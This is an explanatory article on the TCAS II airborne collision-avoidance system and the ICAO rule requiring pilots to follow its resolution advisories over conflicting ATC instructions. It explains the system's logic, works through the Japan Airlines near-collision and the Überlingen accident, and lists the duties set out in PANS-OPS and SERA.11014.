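# Rules that require pilots to follow automated collision-avoidance advisories

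## What the collision-avoidance system does and why it depends on obedience

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) on board airliners tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When it predicts a collision, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or level off, called a resolution advisory (RA). Since 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow an RA even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite, with a few narrow exceptions. Most aircraft do not carry out an RA automatically, so a pilot has to hear it, accept it and fly it within seconds.

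International documents call the function ACAS (airborne collision avoidance system); TCAS is the equipment that performs it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil flying, requires the system on turbine-engined aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or may carry more than 19 passengers. The fullest public account of how it works is the *ACAS Guide* (2021) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe. A successor, ACAS X, selects its advisories by a different method, but pilots are expected to respond in the same way.

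### The last layer, and the people around it

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers that keep airliners apart. The first is planning, such as having eastbound aircraft fly at odd-numbered altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second is air traffic control (ATC), which issues clearances from the ground. The third is collision avoidance, which acts when the first two have failed, mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. Jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the rate of mid-air collisions fell by a factor of nearly a hundred, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Katz and colleagues credit TCAS with an important part of the improvement since the 1990s, alongside better ATC, training and procedures.

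EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) gives some idea of what each layer of protection contributes. It sorted 90 serious losses of separation in cruising airspace by what ended them. Controllers resolved 49. Another 37 ended either because the pilots responded to TCAS or because the aircraft never came close enough to need it. Late visual avoidance resolved one. EUROCONTROL attributes the other three to "Providence (luck)", and in two of those a crew had not followed its RA. The sample covers about a third of the severe events reported in the period and groups real TCAS rescues with cases that needed no rescue, so it can't be used to work out how many collisions the system prevented. It does show that when TCAS fails, the crews have to see and avoid each other in time, and after that only luck can prevent a collision.

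The captain, or pilot-in-command, has final authority over the flight, and TCAS did not change that. ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to governments, quotes the Rules of the Air, under which the captain remains responsible for taking whatever action "will best avert collision", including manoeuvres based on RAs. Two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying handles the controls, and has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the RA. The pilot monitoring watches the instruments and normally works the radio. Either may be the captain.

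TCAS works independently of air traffic control, so a controller may not know that a crew has received an RA. A few countries send RAs automatically to the controller's screen; elsewhere, the controller learns of one only when the crew reports "TCAS RA". After that report, ICAO's procedures say the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports "Clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre, until the controller has acknowledged that the crew is back on its clearance or has accepted a new one. In the seconds before the crew reports the RA, a controller can unknowingly give an instruction that contradicts it, as happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The crew should then reply "Unable, TCAS RA".

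### From a radio reply to a spoken command

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers interrogations from ATC radar with the aircraft's identity and height. TCAS II also interrogates the transponders around it, about once a second when another aircraft is near and less often when it is far away. It calculates the other aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply and reads its height from the reply itself. It measures direction too roughly for a pilot to turn based on the traffic display. Airliners also manoeuvre better vertically than sideways, and every RA that TCAS II gives is vertical.

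TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. If the transponder works but does not report height, the aircraft can set off a warning but never an RA. TCAS II also projects the present motion of both aircraft in a straight line, without accounting for the ATC clearance or the height at which the autopilot will stop a climb. A jet climbing fast towards a level 1,000 ft below another aircraft may therefore get an RA before it levels off as cleared.

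TCAS II bases its alerts mainly on time, because an alarm at a fixed distance would give the crew ample warning of a slow light aircraft but very little of a fighter jet. In 1956 John Morrel, a scientist at the Bendix company, proposed dividing the distance between two aircraft by the speed at which it shrinks, which gives the time left until their closest point of approach. TCAS II repeats this calculation every second for each aircraft it tracks. It issues an alert only if the time is below a threshold and the two aircraft are either already close vertically or about to reach the same level.

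When two aircraft drift together slowly, dividing distance by closing speed can give a comfortable time remaining even though they are very close. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), the logic therefore adds a minimum distance, between 0.2 and 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory (RA), inside which even a slow approach can trigger one. A separate filter holds back RAs when the aircraft will clearly pass far enough apart horizontally.

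The thresholds increase with altitude, according to EUROCONTROL. The right-hand column below gives the vertical miss distance the system is designed to achieve, meaning the height difference between the aircraft at their closest point of approach.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory, seconds before closest approach | Resolution advisory, seconds before closest approach | Target vertical miss distance |
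|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 | none | none |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 ft |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 | 20 | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 | 25 | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 | 30 | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 | 35 | 600 ft |
| Above 42,000 ft | 48 | 35 | 700 ft |

These warning times are nominal, and a sudden manoeuvre by the other aircraft can make them much shorter. The target vertical distances are well below the 1,000 ft that controllers commonly keep between aircraft. TCAS II is meant to prevent a collision, with some allowance for altimeter error and slow pilot responses, not to restore normal separation. Longer warning times would protect better but would also produce more unnecessary alerts.

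The first alert is the traffic advisory (TA). A voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft turns amber on the display. The crew looks for it and prepares for a resolution advisory (RA), but must not manoeuvre on the TA alone, because doing so can create a conflict that air traffic control had prevented. Most TAs are not followed by an RA. In airline data gathered by EUROCONTROL, TAs occurred once every 10 to 15 flights, while RAs occurred once in about 3,000 flights for short- and medium-haul aircraft and once in about 1,050 for long-haul fleets.

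If the danger persists, TCAS II selects an RA in two steps, starting with its sense, which is either up or down. The system projects the other aircraft's path to the closest point of approach, along with two paths for its own aircraft, a climb and a descent at 1,500 ft per minute. It normally picks the one that leaves the larger vertical gap. If that path would cross the other aircraft's height, the system chooses the non-crossing direction instead, provided that this still achieves the target gap. If it does not, the crew may get a crossing RA, which can look from the cockpit like an order to fly at the other aircraft.

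**Choosing the strength.** Next the system selects the mildest advisory in the chosen sense that still achieves the target. For an aircraft climbing towards traffic above it, this may be "Level off, level off", which counts as a downward RA because it keeps the aircraft below the traffic. If levelling off is not enough, the command is "Descend, descend". Some RAs require no change and only forbid certain vertical speeds. The voice says "Monitor vertical speed", and a red band on the instrument marks the rates to avoid. In radar recordings of 1,242 RAs over the busiest part of Europe, EUROCONTROL found that 64% of first advisories were "Level off".

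When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two systems must not choose the same sense (up or down). The system that declares a threat first selects its sense and sends the other a message, repeated at least once a second, that rules out the conflicting choice. If the first system selects an upward sense, the message rules out passing above that aircraft, and the other system then chooses the strength of its own downward RA. Occasionally both systems declare a threat at the same instant and choose the same sense. The system whose transponder has the higher unique 24-bit address then changes its sense.

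Both aircraft receive an RA less often than this description suggests. In the European recordings, this happened in only 170 of 1,072 encounters, or 15.9%. Sometimes the other aircraft had no TCAS II or had its RAs switched off. Often the climbing or descending aircraft gets its RA first, and if that crew responds promptly, the level aircraft never needs one.

The system reassesses the encounter every second. If the aircraft are not separating as predicted, it can strengthen the command, for example from "Descend" to "Increase descent", which calls for 2,500 ft per minute. It can also reverse the command's direction, adding the word "NOW", as in "Climb, climb NOW". Once the aircraft reach the target distance apart, it weakens the command to "Level off" to keep the aircraft from straying further than necessary from its cleared height. Second commands are fairly rare. They followed about 17%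 of first RAs in the European data, and only five of them were reversals and two were increases. Version 7.1, the current standard in Europe, improved the reversal logic after two accidents and simplified the wording of some commands.

When the aircraft start to move apart, or the system calculates that they will pass at a safe horizontal distance, it announces "Clear of conflict" and the crew returns to its clearance. The average resolution advisory (RA) in the recordings lasted 25 seconds. An RA can also end without that announcement if the system loses track of the other aircraft or its own aircraft descends too low.

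Close to the ground, an order to descend could cause a crash, so TCAS II suppresses its commands in stages. It gives no "Descend" RA below about 1,100 ft above the ground and no RA at all below about 1,000 ft (both ±100 ft). Below about 500 ft it also stops announcing TAs aloud, although the symbol stays on the display. The published floors for "Increase descent" differ. EUROCONTROL gives 1,550 ft, while ICAO in 2002 and the FAA in 2011 gave 1,450 ft. TCAS II also stops issuing RAs while a terrain or wind shear warning sounds and for ten seconds afterwards. The 1,000 ft floor leaves a gap in protection around airports, and the collision near Washington in January 2025 happened below that height.

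### The pilot in the calculation

To predict what a climb or descent will achieve, the logic must assume how the pilot will fly it. For a first RA, it assumes that the pilot begins to respond after five seconds, accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, and then holds 1,500 ft per minute. For a strengthened or reversed RA, it assumes a delay of two and a half seconds and an acceleration of about a third of g.

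Following an advisory usually takes only a small change in pitch. European guidance quoted by EUROCONTROL gives a rule of thumb that the change needed to reach 1,500 ft per minute from level flight, in degrees, is 1,000 divided by the true airspeed in knots. That is 4 degrees at 250 knots and 2 degrees at 500 knots. Pulling harder than the display demands may take the aircraft into the next layer of traffic. The model does, however, require a prompt response. Within five seconds, the pilot must hear the command, find the right part of the instrument, disconnect the autopilot and start to move the nose, and may well be in the middle of a radio call.

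The system uses this model to choose the sense and strength of an advisory before it has any evidence of how the real pilot will behave. If the crew responds late, weakly or not at all, the advisory is wrong by the system's own criteria, because the system would have chosen a stronger one, or perhaps one in the opposite sense, if it could have predicted that response. It can correct the advisory afterwards, but by then part of the warning time has gone.

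### Twenty-five seconds

Avoiding a collision depends heavily on each crew's response. In a simplified case, an eastbound and a westbound airliner are flying level at 8,000 ft on an exact collision course. At that height, TCAS II issues resolution advisories 25 seconds before the closest point of approach. If the aircraft are closing at 500 knots, they are then about 3.5 nautical miles apart. The eastbound crew hears "Climb, climb" and the westbound crew hears "Descend, descend".

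Suppose the eastbound pilot responds exactly as the model assumes. For five seconds nothing happens. Then the aircraft accelerates upwards at 0.25 g, which is about 8 ft per second squared, until it reaches 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second. That takes 3.1 seconds and gains about 39 ft:

½ × 25 ft/s × 3.1 s ≈ 39 ft

There remain 16.9 seconds of steady climb:

25 ft/s × 16.9 s ≈ 422 ft

The total is about 460 ft. If the westbound crew does the same thing downwards, the aircraft pass about 920 ft apart.

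That figure holds only if the commands stay unchanged to the end. The target vertical separation at 8,000 ft is 350 ft. The two aircraft would together reach it about 14 seconds after the RAs began, and the system would then issue level-off commands to both crews. The actual separation would be between 350 and 920 ft.

If the westbound crew ignores its RA and stays level, the eastbound jet's climb alone produces 460 ft of separation. This is above the target, so one obedient crew is enough in this geometry. That figure assumes the eastbound pilot reacts in five seconds. Each further second of delay reduces the separation by 25 ft, so a pilot who takes ten seconds gets about 335 ft, which is below the target.

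If the westbound crew climbs instead, perhaps because a controller has told it to, both aircraft go up at the same rate and are still at the same height 25 seconds later. The eastbound pilot's correct response produces no separation unless one of the systems orders a reversal in time. Had the westbound crew stayed level, the aircraft would still have gained half of the available separation. That difference explains why ICAO's procedures, besides telling pilots to follow an RA, separately forbid them to manoeuvre against one.

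### What one crew's inaction does to the other aircraft

Modelling from 2002 suggested that TCAS II would cut the risk of a mid-air collision in Europe to about a fifth. EUROCONTROL considers pilots' responses to RAs the most important single factor in the system's performance. A crew that ignores an RA loses its own protection. Training objectives that ICAO first circulated in 1997 and sent to governments again in August 2002 also require pilots to understand that, when both aircraft have ACAS, ignoring an RA makes the other aircraft's system less effective than if their own aircraft had carried none.

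The harm appears when the unresponsive aircraft is not flying level. In the worked example, the westbound jet was level, so the eastbound jet got its 460 ft even though the westbound crew did nothing. It would have got the same from a level aircraft with no TCAS II. The result could be different if the westbound jet began to climb on a controller's instruction. Without TCAS II, the westbound jet would send no message limiting the eastbound jet's system, which could choose a descent at the outset or change to one as the climb developed. But the westbound jet's TCAS II has already selected "Descend" and sent a message that confines the other aircraft to upward RAs. The eastbound crew therefore climbs to make room for the westbound jet's descent, while the westbound jet is climbing too.

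A reversal can resolve the conflict, but coordination restricts reversals too. In an encounter between two TCAS II aircraft, only the one with the lower transponder address may normally start a reversal in response to how the encounter develops, and only once. If the westbound jet has the lower address, the eastbound jet's system has to wait for the westbound jet's system to reverse, even though the westbound crew is disregarding its advisories. Version 7.1 relaxes this priority in one especially dangerous case, when both aircraft are climbing or descending together at almost the same height.

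ICAO deduces its point from the system's design, not from collision data. EUROCONTROL words it more carefully, saying that a failure to respond "may" leave the other aircraft worse protected than if the first had no ACAS. In some geometries it makes no difference, as the level case shows, but the reasoning is sound. ICAO's ACAS manual accordingly calls it potentially dangerous to leave RAs switched on and then not follow them. TCAS II also has a TA-only mode, which gives traffic advisories but no RAs, and other aircraft's systems treat an aircraft in that mode as unequipped. If a crew does not intend to respond to RAs, using this mode at least does not restrict the other system's choice of RA. But the crew loses the main benefit of its own system, so ICAO reserves the mode for special cases, such as in-flight failures that limit the aircraft's performance and close-proximity operations that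 a state has specifically approved.

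## How two accidents produced one rule

Before November 2003, ICAO's operating procedures did not cover cases where a controller's instruction contradicted a resolution advisory (RA). In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets almost collided after one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Seventeen months later, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, after their crews split in the same way, killing 71 people.

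### The texts before 2002

In its 2004 report on Überlingen, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU) compared the texts then in force. The Rules of the Air, Annex 2 to ICAO's founding convention, left the decision to the captain and mentioned RAs only as one possible basis for it. PANS-OPS, ICAO's procedures for aircraft operations, gave pilots even more latitude. It treated TCAS as an aid and left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" over how to resolve a conflict. The BFU considered this freedom incompatible with a system that depends on both crews following its advisories.

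ICAO gave firmer advice in less prominent places. In Annex 10, a volume of mainly technical specifications, it warned that manoeuvring opposite to an RA could reduce separation and "must be avoided". In training objectives that it circulated in 1997, it said that if an RA and a controller's instruction conflict, "the pilot should follow the RA", but this was item 12 in a list of responses, in an attachment to a letter. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, repeated this advice in a 1998 leaflet, but only as a recommendation, and neither of the airlines in the Überlingen collision came from a member state.

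National texts varied. In October 2001 the FAA advised pilots to respond to an RA immediately unless doing so would be unsafe or they could see the other aircraft and be sure of staying clear of it. A crew that did not respond became responsible for a safe outcome. The BFU considered this text clear. Germany also said that pilots should follow RAs, with a similar exception for traffic in sight, but its air traffic regulations called RAs "recommendations". Russia had its own right-of-way rule for two aircraft converging at the same height, which required a pilot to descend if the other aircraft was on the left and climb if it was on the right. TCAS does not take such a rule into account when it selects a direction.

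In its guide, the manufacturer of the TCAS units in both Überlingen aircraft described its product as a "backup" to ATC and to looking out of the window. It also told pilots not to delay or modify their response to an RA that was inconsistent with their clearance. The BFU feared that a pilot who had just heard from the controller would take "backup" to mean that the controller had priority. The word fairly describes a system that acts when the others have failed, but such a pilot has little reason to think that ATC has failed.

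The two airlines had turned this material into quite different manuals and courses:

| | DHL's Boeing 757 crew (Bahrain) | Bashkirian Airlines' Tupolev crew (Russia) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an RA | Manoeuvre immediately, unless the crew has identified the traffic and is certain that no change of path is necessary | A "recommendation to the crew" |
| Manoeuvre against an RA | Never | Prohibited |
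| TCAS and ATC | TCAS is the last defence | Obeying ATC is among the most important means of avoiding a collision; TCAS is additional |
| Course | Part of a day in a classroom | 40 hours of theory and 8 of practice aboard a parked aircraft |
| Simulator practice with RAs | Yes | None |

Both manuals banned manoeuvres against an RA, but they differed on whether the crew had to follow one. The Tupolev manual also ranked the controller first, and it gave no instruction for a crew that could obey the controller only by breaking the ban.

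### A warning over Japan

On 31 January 2001 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing away from Tokyo while a DC-10 of the same airline approached from South Korea. The controller meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but told the 747 instead. The 747 had started to descend when its TCAS commanded a climb, but its captain kept descending. The DC-10's TCAS commanded a descent and its crew complied, so both jets were descending towards the same point.

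It was daylight, and the pilots saw each other in time for a last evasive manoeuvre. The 747's sudden dive threw people and trolleys around the cabin and injured about 100 of those on board, but nobody died.

The Japanese investigators' report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. According to ICAO's summary, the investigators wanted ICAO's documents to warn more strongly against manoeuvring opposite to a resolution advisory (RA), and to put more emphasis on following an RA even when a controller has given a conflicting instruction.

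### One controller in Zurich

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots aboard was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 60 passengers and nine crew was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were over Germany, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the Swiss control centre in Zurich. The Boeing reached 36,000 ft at 21:29:50 UTC. Twenty-one seconds later, the Tupolev's crew made their first call to Zurich and reported the same height. The aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart on tracks that crossed at right angles, and the controller did not notice the conflict.

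Two controllers were on the night shift. One had gone to rest at about 21:15 in a lounge beyond calling distance, a practice the centre had followed on quiet nights for years with management's knowledge. The other was left to handle all of Zurich's airspace and some of the supervisor's duties. An assistant stayed in the room but was not qualified to control traffic.

Technicians were changing the centre's systems that night. They had put the radar into a fallback mode, which raised the required distance between aircraft at the same height from 5 to 7 nautical miles and removed the on-screen conflict alert. The controller did not know the alert was missing. According to the BFU, it would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, early enough for a routine instruction to keep the aircraft apart. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring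 centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault.

Then a delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen. The controller had to handle it from a second workstation, with a different frequency and radar scale, and lost time trying to phone the airport. In Karlsruhe, German controllers received their own conflict alert at 21:33:24 and tried to phone Zurich eleven times. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules did not allow them to intervene without consulting the responsible controller. The BFU thought they were right not to, since the broadcast would have caused confusion and perhaps reached neither crew.

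The controller had until 21:33:49 to order one aircraft to descend in time to preserve the required separation, but gave the order a minute after that.

Much of this was foreseeable. The company's safety unit did not know about the technical work, so nobody assessed its risks. Neither controller had read the written instructions, but reading them would have made little difference because they did not explain which functions the controllers would lose. Two staff members in the room might have helped, but nobody had told the controller why they were there. The centre had written conditions for letting one person run a sector in the daytime, including a fully working radar and an on-screen conflict alert, but it had no written procedure for doing so at night.

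Chris Johnson, who reviewed the investigation for EUROCONTROL in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), thought that even the BFU had paid too little attention to how an organisation should assess the risks of such work beforehand. Johnson also found that the Swiss authorities had sound safety principles on paper but lacked the staff and experience to apply them, and that they had missed the chance to learn from two earlier near misses.

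### The last fifty seconds

Five men sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat, supervised by an instructor in the right seat, who worked the radio and whom the BFU considered the captain. Behind them were a navigator, a flight engineer and a copilot who had no duties on this flight. The crew had been watching the Boeing on the TCAS display for more than a minute and a half and knew that it was at their altitude. The Boeing's crew had apparently not noticed the Tupolev, and the Boeing's copilot had just handed over the controls and left for the toilet at the back of the cockpit.

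| Seconds to collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic"; the copilot heads back to his seat |
| 43 | The controller begins an order to descend quickly to 35,000 ft because of crossing traffic | |
| 38 | The instructor tells the commander to descend | |
| 36 | "Climb, climb", just as the commander pushes the nose down | "Descend, descend" |
| 34 | | The captain has disconnected the autopilot and is starting down |
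| 33 | The copilot points out that TCAS commands a climb; the instructor answers, "He is guiding us down" | |
| 30 | The commander pulls back a little and the descent stops steepening | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 27 | The commander pushes the nose down again | |
| 22 | | "Increase descent"; the captain complies |
| 19 | The controller reports traffic to the right; the Boeing is on the left | |
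| 13 | | The crew radios "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | "Increase climb"; the copilot again points out the command | |
| 2 | | The captain pushes the control column fully forward |
| 1 | The commander pulls up sharply | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

The Boeing's tail fin struck the Tupolev's left wing and fuselage. The Tupolev broke up in the air, and the Boeing, which had lost most of its fin, crashed a few kilometres away.

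The Boeing was about 50 ft lower than the Tupolev, so TCAS issued "Descend" to the Boeing and "Climb" to the Tupolev to keep their paths from crossing. The controller's radar showed both aircraft at practically the same height, which gave no reason to choose one over the other. If the controller had told the Boeing to descend, the order would have agreed with the RAs.

The instructor never discussed the contradiction with the commander. The BFU offered three possible explanations but could not choose between them: great trust in controllers, doubt about whether an RA justified departing from an ATC instruction, or not knowing that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite command. The controller's second order then cut the conversation short and seemed to confirm the decision. The copilot, the only one who questioned it, was junior to the instructor and had no official role.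 The BFU thought the commander's slight pull on the controls was probably an adjustment to a steep descent, though it might have been a late reaction to the RA.

The Boeing's captain followed TCAS, alone at first, and reached a vertical speed of 1,500 ft per minute twelve seconds after disconnecting the autopilot. The crew reported the RA to ATC 23 seconds after it occurred, because the captain had been busy flying and then Zurich and the Tupolev had been using the frequency. Both pilots began the report at once, which garbled the start, while the Airbus was calling the controller on the other frequency. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

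Neither crew could have avoided the collision by eye, as the pilots over Japan had, because the aircraft were closing at about 710 knots on a moonless night. Each crew could see the other aircraft's lights but had no reference for judging its height or distance. The lights would have seemed to grow quickly only in the last few seconds. TCAS did not prevent the collision either, because version 7.0 did not reverse its advisories. Engineers had already developed a correction for this weakness.

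The report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, include objections from three of the states involved. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the RA because they were already at 35,500 ft and the controller had told them of traffic above, at 36,000 ft. The recorded data do not support this explanation of the crew's original decision. The Tupolev was still at about 36,000 ft when the "Climb" command came. The controller reported the traffic about 16 seconds later, and the aircraft passed 35,500 ft only after that. Russia's argument is stronger for the final seconds, when climbing would have taken the crew toward where they believed the other aircraft was.

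Switzerland wanted the report to list as a further cause that the Tupolev had descended below the 35,000 ft the controller had assigned. Bahrain, by contrast, objected because it thought the findings made individuals look at fault when the Swiss company had put them in an impossible position.

The BFU named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against its RA as the immediate causes. It also named three systemic causes. Two concerned the management of the Zurich centre, which had failed to keep its workstations staffed and had tolerated the practice of leaving one controller alone. The third was the rules on TCAS, which the BFU called "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory".

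### From a letter to a rule

ICAO wrote to governments on 30 August 2002, two months after the collision. It cited both accidents and asked states to ensure that their own and their airlines' documents stressed the importance of following an RA, even against a controller's instruction. It also asked for training and regular checks of crews' responses. The letter created no new duty but brought together text that ICAO had already published in several places. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, the technical body that reviews such rules, was to take up the Japanese recommendations in October.

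On 1 October, long before finishing its investigation, the BFU asked ICAO for a stronger requirement in Annex 2, Annex 6 (on the operation of aircraft) and PANS-OPS. Pilots would have to obey RAs whether a contrary ATC instruction came before, during or after the RA, unless it was too dangerous to comply. The word "before" mattered because the Tupolev's crew had received the controller's order seven seconds before the RA and had already begun to carry it out.

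In November 2003, nearly three years after the near-collision over Japan, ICAO amended PANS-OPS. The amendment required pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) even if it conflicted with an ATC instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This made the 1997 advice an operating procedure.

In its final report of May 2004, the BFU also asked ICAO to make the wording uniform across the annexes, the procedures and the guidance. It proposed that pilots should never manoeuvre against an RA "nor maintain a vertical rate in the opposite sense". The second part covers a pilot who is already descending when told to climb, and who could otherwise claim not to have started a contrary manoeuvre. Other recommendations dealt with the manufacturer's guide, simulator training in Russia and the automatic transmission of RAs to controllers. EUROCONTROL's George Paulson told FlightGlobal, in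 *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, that Europe needed TCAS regulation that it enforced in common.

Of the 19 recommendations that Johnson lists, ten went to the Swiss regulator and only six to ICAO. The Swiss ones included at least two controllers on active duty at all times, a conflict alert that sounds until somebody acknowledges it, and telephones that switch automatically to the backup system. The rule on RAs became the best-known result of Überlingen, but most of the BFU's proposals were meant to prevent situations where a crew would need it.

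### Would a clear rule have prevented the collision?

EUROCONTROL's specialists simulated the encounter for the BFU and found that the first pair of RAs would have produced a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed them accurately. It is harder to determine whether a clearer text would have made the Tupolev's crew comply.

In its account of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the FAA reports that investigators concluded that each crew followed its airline's training, and that the difference between the two airlines' procedures led to the accident. This oversimplifies what happened. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against an RA. That prohibition was the clearest guidance the crew had on the subject, and they violated it.

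The Boeing crew's prompt response also does not show that a better manual was enough. They had no contrary order because the controller never spoke to them about the conflict. Their simulator sessions had not included an RA that contradicted ATC either, so nobody knows what they would have done in the Tupolev crew's place.

Other obstacles would have remained whatever the wording. None of the Tupolev's crew had practised RAs in a simulator, and according to their airline none had received one in flight. They received the RA just as they had committed to the opposite manoeuvre, on the order of a controller who sounded urgent and seemed to know the full traffic situation. The BFU assumed they would have followed TCAS if the controller's order had not come first.

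Still, a rule could have helped in that cockpit. The copilot saw the contradiction within three seconds but could only report what TCAS was commanding. If a rule had clearly given TCAS priority, he could have told the instructor that they had to climb. A junior pilot might not have said so, and the instructor might not have listened, but they still had about thirty seconds left.

The case for the rule does not depend on how that argument about one crew is settled. The BFU also concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. Either the controller or TCAS could have separated the aircraft alone, but they collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Pilots therefore needed to know in advance which one every other crew would follow.

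ICAO had good reason to give priority to TCAS rather than the controller. The controller had given an order to only one of the aircraft, while TCAS had given coordinated commands to both. Telling pilots to prefer ATC instructions would not have stopped the Boeing from descending, unless its crew had also treated their existing clearance as a reason to ignore the RA. The controller's information was also older. Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, whereas TCAS recalculates every second. When the controller told the Tupolev about traffic at 36,000 ft, the Boeing was already some 400 ft lower. By the time TCAS issues an RA, the controller's attempt to keep the aircraft apart has usually failed or come too late.

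## How the rule is written, from the international standard to the airline manual

Once a resolution advisory (RA) sounds, a crew has eight duties, of which following it is the best known. ICAO lists them in PANS-OPS, and since 2018 they have been in the third volume, ICAO's *Aircraft Operations* (2018). The European Union adopted the list almost word for word in its rules of the air, as SERA.11014, and the United Kingdom kept that law when it left the EU. Under the British text, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* (the CAA is the Civil Aviation Authority), pilots must:

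1. respond immediately by following the RA as indicated, unless this would endanger the aircraft;
2. do so even if air traffic control (ATC) has told them to fly differently;
3. never fly against the direction of the RA;
4. tell ATC, as soon as their workload permits, about any RA that requires them to depart from their clearance or instruction;
5. comply promptly if the RA changes;
6. alter the flight path no more than the RA requires;
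7. return promptly to the clearance when the conflict is over;
8. tell ATC when they return.

Pilots must also keep the system in a mode that produces RAs unless equipment faults, abnormal procedures or performance limits prevent it. Without this requirement, they could avoid all eight duties by switching RAs off.

### What each duty prevents

Pilots and controllers have no time for discussion during an RA. EUROCONTROL's *When ATC meets TCAS II* (2007), a bulletin for pilots and controllers, describes a regional jet that descended to the wrong level after the controller missed an incorrect readback. A turboprop without TCAS was already at that level. The jet's pilot told the controller about an RA but did not change the jet's path. The two then discussed for almost 30 seconds which level the controller had assigned, and the aircraft came within 1.6 nautical miles of each other at the same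 height. The pilot filed no report, so EUROCONTROL could not determine what the RA had commanded.

Pilots must follow an RA over a conflicting ATC instruction, whether the controller's mistake was honest or careless. In another of EUROCONTROL's cases, a controller mistakenly cleared an Airbus A320 to climb through the level of a Boeing 737. When the ground system alerted the controller, he or she told the Airbus to descend again and the Boeing to climb. This looked right on the radar display, but the display lagged and the Airbus was already above the Boeing, by 700 ft according to its pilot. The controller saw this at the next update and told the Airbus to stay up, but its pilot had already started down. TCAS then commanded the Airbus to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both crews complied, although ATC had last told the Boeing to climb, and the aircraft passed 1,080 ft and 1.6 nautical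 miles apart.

SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, an article in an online aviation safety library, explains why controllers take longer than TCAS to respond to a conflict. They have to notice the conflict, assess it, devise a solution and radio it to the pilots on a channel that may be busy. TCAS does the equivalent within a second.

The ban on opposite manoeuvres adds to the duty to follow an RA, because the exception for endangering the aircraft applies only to that duty. A pilot who has a good reason not to follow a climb RA may therefore stay level, but is not permitted to descend. The ban also addresses the worst outcome. In a third case from EUROCONTROL, a Boeing 777 climbed through its cleared level by mistake, towards an Airbus A319. The two crews were talking to different controllers, who had no time to consult each other and both ordered a descent. TCAS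 commanded the Airbus to descend and the Boeing to climb. The Boeing's pilot obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended, and they were 1.6 nautical miles apart when both passed about 10,600 ft.

Germany's investigators wanted the ban on manoeuvring against an RA to cover pilots who keep descending when told to climb. ICAO addressed this case in an explanatory note instead. The text of *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* that ICAO presented to a conference in 2003 warns that a "lack of manoeuvres" can also lead to a collision if it leaves the aircraft moving against the RA. SERA.11014 includes the ban but not the note. The omission matters little in practice, because a pilot who keeps descending is not following a "Climb" command.

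An RA overrides only the vertical part of an instruction. An older European rule for airlines, quoted by SKYbrary, made this explicit by referring to a conflict with the "vertical element" of an ATC instruction. Crews can usually make a turn the controller has ordered while they climb or descend for TCAS, and the turn may greatly increase the distance between the aircraft. EUROCONTROL describes a Boeing 737 and an Airbus A320 that were approaching each other on opposite tracks when the controller turned both. They passed 3.7 nautical miles apart, compared with the 0.2 nautical miles expected without the turns.

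The same encounter shows why pilots must obey a changed RA. TCAS first commanded the Boeing to climb and the Airbus to descend. But the controller had just ordered the Boeing to descend at its maximum rate, and it was already descending at more than 3,000 ft per minute. TCAS then reversed both commands. The Boeing's pilot descended faster, while the Airbus pilot stopped descending but did not climb. The Boeing's steep descent helped produce a vertical gap of 830 ft. If the Airbus pilot had kept following the original command, both aircraft would have been descending.

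The limit on deviations matters because an excessive response may create a conflict with a third aircraft or injure people in the cabin, according to current guidance from the US regulator, the FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024). Even ordinary responses can disturb traffic. *Follow the RA!* (Tremaud, 2003), a paper for Airbus operators, gives figures from events reported to the French authorities. Aircraft deviated from their assigned altitude by less than 600 ft in two thirds of the events, yet controllers considered that 30% of the events had hindered their management of traffic.

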